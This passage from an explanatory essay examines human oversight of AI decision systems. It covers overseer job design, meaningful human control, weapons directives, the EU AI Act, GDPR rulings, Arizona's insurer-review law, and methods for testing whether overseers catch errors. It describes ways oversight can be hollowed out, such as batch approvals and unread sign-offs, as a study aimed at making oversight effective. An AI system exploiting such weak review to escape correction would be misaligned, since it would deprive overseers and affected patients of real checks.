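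The study had no comparison group, and the participants who stayed to the end had spent months with the researchers. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to trust the researchers. The interviews are good evidence that participation can win over those who take part, but they don't show that it would reassure someone who only hears that others did.

Participation may also affect opinions more than behaviour. In an experiment by Korowicz and Thommes (2025), cited in *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (Yuen, 2026), users strongly preferred models that people and algorithms had developed together. Neither this preference nor a choice of model significantly changed how much they relied on the advice. Any goodwill may also fade, because repeated consultation without visible results can wear people out, according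 to *The Right to AI* (2025).

### What overseers want from the job

The people who oversee an AI are also its users, and a badly designed job can make them careless. In Faas and colleagues' 2025 workshops, 12 experts checked an AI's grades, then discussed what had made the work unpleasant and designed better screens on paper. Some had felt useless, bored or tired. One disliked taking points away from students, while another found the work more satisfying by looking for students the AI had wrongly failed.

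The groups wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, insight into the AI's strengths and reasoning, a meaningful contribution, and contact with others. Their designs included filters for borderline grades, reminders to take breaks, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying and produced twelve points for designers to consider.

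Some of the ideas could weaken oversight. Two groups removed the "accept or reject" choice for each test and kept only a button to finish. This discourages overseers from regrading everything, but one click then approves every unchanged grade, including those nobody has read. Others wanted a humanlike AI colleague to talk to, but Faas and colleagues warn that this may increase bias. The participants were aged 20 to 32, and nobody tested whether the paper designs helped people catch more errors. A hospital could still use similar workshops to find out why its doctors dislike checking recommendations.

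### The person decided about

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight focuses on the wrong person by examining whether a judge or doctor exercises good judgment with the machine's help. Ji would also ask whether the person the decision affects has room to understand, question and reshape it.

Ji finds a related weakness in recourse, which means telling people what they would have to change to get a different result. Recourse usually begins after someone else has set the goal. Telling the man's family that he would have got the bed if he had been likely to benefit more is accurate but useless, since he can't change that. It also doesn't address their complaint that expected benefit shouldn't have outweighed a promise.

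Ji's argument is philosophical and mainly concerns choices that shape a whole life, such as a career. It still applies to most of the experiments on oversight, which include physicians, drivers or programmers but not the people they might harm. But an overseer's skill matters to those people too. A patient with the wrong blood results on file needs a doctor who notices the error, and may be too ill to question anything.

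Answering a survey about priorities doesn't give someone a say in their own case either. The man might have voted for expected benefit and still want to tell the doctor that she is wrong about his condition. Some laws give people a right to human review, but a review next week is no use to someone who needs the bed tonight. The hospital could instead have a nurse tell both families what the software recommends and why, and let the doctor hold the bed for ten minutes while they respond. If a colleague had promised the man the bed by telephone, his family might be the only people present who knew.

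## What the law demands of human oversight, and how to test it

Laws on human oversight usually require a person who understands the machine and can overrule it. They rarely require evidence that this person changes any outcomes, so an organisation may be able to comply just by assigning someone the role and documenting their training.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate about autonomous weapons before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition that also covers civilian machines. They argue that being in the loop isn't enough for meaningful control, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may lack the information or options to influence what happens.

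Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man fails the first requirement if he sees that someone in the street needs help but a phobia keeps him indoors. A brainwashed person fails the second because the reasons they act on are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions, called tracking and tracing, for a machine and the people around it.

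Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons, and would behave differently if they were different. The paper gives the example of image software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The software was right as long as only the wolves stood in snow, but it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

The invented hospital could test tracking by changing one fact at a time in a copy of a patient's record. The recommendation should be able to change if the woman's infection clears up, but not if only her surname changes. If the software has no field for promises, the doctor's promise to the man can't affect its recommendation, so the software fails to track a reason many people would consider relevant. But the tracking condition applies to the software and its users together, so the hospital may still meet it if the doctor on duty knows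 about the promise and has time to act on it.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when no one person has both kinds of understanding. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the hospital, the supplier's engineers might know that the software ignores promises, while the doctor, who has to face the man's family, assumes that it took the promise into account.

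Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. People can also exercise control in advance, for instance by building separate lanes for cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that following official procedures isn't always enough, because a procedure can require a commander to assess a weapon's software without making the commander able to do so. Naming the doctor as the responsible person has the same weakness, and may only make her a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

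The account leaves open whose reasons count. If the hospital's ethics committee had decided that promises should not affect who gets a bed, software that ignored promises would be tracking the committee's reasons. A system under meaningful human control can also do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack controls it and is therefore to blame.

### Rules for weapons

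The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set one level for all weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

Some supporters of "meaningful human control" consider "judgment" too passive, because a commander could judge a weapon suitable before launching it and have no way to influence it afterwards. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, though, a decision made before launch can be enough for meaningful control if the commander understands the weapon and uses it only where it can respond to the relevant reasons. So the practical difference between requiring judgment and requiring control depends on what a commander must know and where the weapon may operate.

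Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. By early October 2026 the talks had not produced a binding treaty. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text that most others support.

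### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

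Oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to implement, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these measures must enable the overseer to do five things.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in the invented hospital |
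|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The doctor knows that the software ignores promises |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept recommendations too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 40 per cent is a risk of serious deterioration, not of death |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can give the man the bed |
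| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She can switch off the recommendations without losing the monitors |

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

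On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it, which does not mean that they can resist it. In the experiment on flattering chatbots, warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had little or no effect on its influence. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text gives deployers their own duties. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk covered by the Act, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. For many of these systems, they must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. In the hospital, being told this could give the man's family a reason to ask about the promise.

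The privacy association IAPP says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams often treat an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight properly. A chart can show that the doctor reports to the head of intensive care, but not whether she has time to check a recommendation at three in the morning, or whether her superiors would support her if she rejected it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, claims that people who override these systems suffer for it. This is an opinion article, but a hospital could investigate the claim by looking at what happened to staff who rejected recommendations.

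These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and the second to 2 August 2028. The hospital's date would depend on whether its software counted as emergency triage or as a medical device.

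The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for the changes. Standards matter especially for oversight, because a provider can't easily show that oversight is "effective" until someone has specified how to measure it.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person (A&O Shearman, *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*). Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent (Mondaq, *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA*).

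The word "solely" in the GDPR gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. *Humanwashing* warns that people may lose the GDPR's protection whenever a human takes some part in the decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder to avoid that protection this way in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the lender's decision, but IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* reports that the CJEU rejected this argument. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU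 also reasoned that applicants would otherwise lose protections, including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

The ruling shifts attention from who formally decides to how much the score determines the result. If doctors in the invented hospital followed 990 of 1,000 recommendations, a patient could argue that the recommendation was the real decision. The argument might fail because SCHUFA, unlike the hospital, passed its score to a separate company, and doctors who agree with the software may have examined every case themselves. The hospital would have a stronger case if it had evidence of how the doctors reached their decisions.

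### Human review before a health plan says no

A narrower rule for health insurers took effect in Arizona after 30 June 2026. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer refuses a claim as not medically necessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The same applies before an insurer directly denies prior authorisation, the approval a doctor seeks before giving a treatment.

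The enacted law does not mention AI, although the Arizona Legislature had considered an earlier version that expressly barred insurers from using AI to deny claims. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes the final law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. The wording has that effect for these denials, but it applies equally to a recommendation from a nurse or a consultant. Insurers may still use software to collect evidence and recommend a denial. They may also approve claims without this review, so the director only has to review decisions that could leave a patient without treatment.

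The law sets no minimum time for a review. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes large insurers whose software makes thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases and approve the rest in batches, and the log records only a name and a time. The article, which comes from a company that works in this field, gives no data on how common the practice is. Still, approving denials in batches would be hard to reconcile with a duty to review them individually.

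A simple calculation can show when a reviewer has too many cases. A director who needs ten minutes per denial can review 48 in an eight-hour day. A director who signs 500 denials in that day spends less than a minute on each.

### Rules that can make bad systems look safe

The researcher Ben Green sees a more basic problem than weak enforcement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that these policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the policies do harm, because an agency can answer criticism of faulty software by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. In a passage quoted in *Humanwashing*, Green writes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

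Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone, which supports Green's criticism. But the finding did not hold for tasks that people did better than the AI. The criticism is therefore strongest where the machine is more accurate than the overseer, or where the overseer has too little time or information to correct it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show that people can carry out the oversight it proposes. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's evidence and decide whether to approve the system.

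The main drawback of this proposal is delay. If the hospital's software did save lives, patients could die while the hospital gathered evidence. Doctors working without software also make mistakes, and nobody makes them prove their accuracy before each new shift pattern. Testing on past cases would shorten the delay, and a hospital that skipped this testing would be using its patients to find out whether its oversight worked.

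*Humanwashing* applies a similar criticism to how systems are described. The term, modeled on "greenwashing", refers to descriptions that mention a human to make a system sound safe, without disclosing its drawbacks. The paper recommends asking whether the human helps train the machine or takes part in its decisions, and what evidence shows that the human has any effect. It does not measure how common humanwashing is, but its planned work includes surveying how often people override AI and observing them at work.

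In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) criticises oversight rules for focusing on one person and one machine. She argues that people's ability to oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, with developers and with those affected by their decisions. A doctor who sees a precise-looking risk score may not ask a colleague's opinion, and may over time become less willing to hear criticism. Developers may misunderstand a ward unless they have watched its staff work together.

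This fits the invented hospital well, since the crucial fact about the promise comes only from a colleague's telephone call. However, Banks offers a theory rather than a trial, and contact with colleagues can also weaken a check if a junior doctor simply agrees with a senior one. A hospital could have doctors record their own views before they talk, to get the benefits of both independence and discussion.

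### What a human decision is worth beyond accuracy

Green's critics can reply that accuracy isn't the only reason to have a person decide. Some people believe that leaving a life-or-death decision to a machine is wrong in itself, however good the machine is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute this view, as applied to weapons, to the Holy See and others. On this view, the man in the hospital is entitled to have someone consider him as a person, even if that doesn't make a good decision more likely.

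A human decision can also give people someone to appeal to and hold to account, even if the overseer catches no more errors than the software would. Where the GDPR allows automated decisions under a contract or by consent, people can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

They depend on the overseer doing something. A doctor who approves the recommendation unread has not considered the man as a person, and she has no reasons to give his family. The reply therefore justifies having a human make the decision, even if that takes longer and perhaps produces a few more errors, but it doesn't justify approval without review. Article 14 also doesn't rest on dignity alone. Its stated purpose is to reduce risks, and whether oversight reduces them is an empirical question.

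A hospital could also separate the two jobs. An automated check might be better at finding mixed-up blood results, while a doctor or nurse would be better at listening to the man's family and deciding whether his case is an exception.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, researchers would watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and correctly override wrong decisions.

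Checklists are easy to use, but an organisation can tick every box and still have ineffective oversight. Experiments provide better evidence but need time and expertise, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. An organisation may also have to repeat its experiments after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always justify it afterwards.

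Some requirements are hard to test by either method. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so there may be no agreed answer to mark the overseer against. Testers can use the invented hospital to check whether doctors notice the wrong patient's blood results. When doctors choose between the man and the woman, testers can check only whether they follow the agreed priorities, notice possible exceptions and give reasons others can examine.

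### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Override rates are easy to collect, but they are not enough on their own to judge oversight. A low rate may mean that the software is good, as a supplier might claim, or that staff approve everything, as a critic might.

Suppose three hospitals each process 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and doctors in each override 20 of them.

| Hospital | Wrong recommendations | Overrides that were right | Errors after review |
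|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 40 |

All three hospitals have an override rate of 2 per cent, but the doctors in hospital A corrected every error, those in B missed most of them, and those in C left every error in place and added 20 more. A high rate would be just as ambiguous, since it could come from bad software or from doctors who distrust good software.

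To tell these hospitals apart, someone has to judge whether the decisions were right. A panel of doctors could review a random sample of cases without knowing what the software recommended or what the first doctor decided. The sample must include accepted recommendations, because a panel that saw only overrides would find nothing wrong in hospital B. Patients' outcomes can help, but they rarely show whether a decision was right. If the woman gets the bed and survives, nobody can observe what would have happened if the man had got it.

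### Testing the overseer and the job

The hospital needs to know its doctors' catch rate as well as their false-override rate. It can plant errors without endangering anyone by using copies of old records, or by intercepting a planted recommendation before it affects care. It also needs to plant enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If doctors catch 8 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 64 per cent. If they catch 80 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 33 to 47 per cent.

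Very short review times are a useful warning sign. If reading the relevant notes takes at least a minute and most approvals take five seconds, the doctors can't be reading them. But a long time doesn't prove careful work, because someone may leave a screen open while answering the telephone. Overseers may also have AI do the review for them. McClune cites a 404 Media report that contractors hired to grade OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A better measure is whether overseers open the records they need and spend longer on cases where the system turns out to be wrong.

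Testing the power to stop the system requires a drill. In a simulation, the hospital could give a night-shift nurse a reason to halt the software that adjusts a blood-pressure drug. Observers would record how long she takes to find the control, whether the pump enters a safe state and whether she thinks she needs permission. Permission matters because the night shift has no control if only a day manager may use the stop button.

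The most informative test compares the software alone, doctors alone, and doctors who see the software's recommendation. Researchers could run it on past cases with known errors. If doctors who see the recommendation let through as many harmful errors as the software alone, their review is not reducing that risk. Researchers should also report results for different groups of patients, because a better average can hide worse decisions for a few groups.

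Old records favour the software in one respect, because they leave out the telephone calls, the look of a patient and the families' objections, which may be where a doctor contributes most. A realistic simulation should include some of this information, for example by having an actor play the man's daughter and mention the promise. If doctors still miss it, the hospital can give them fewer cases or more time and test them again. If that doesn't help, the hospital should stop presenting their approval as a safeguard.
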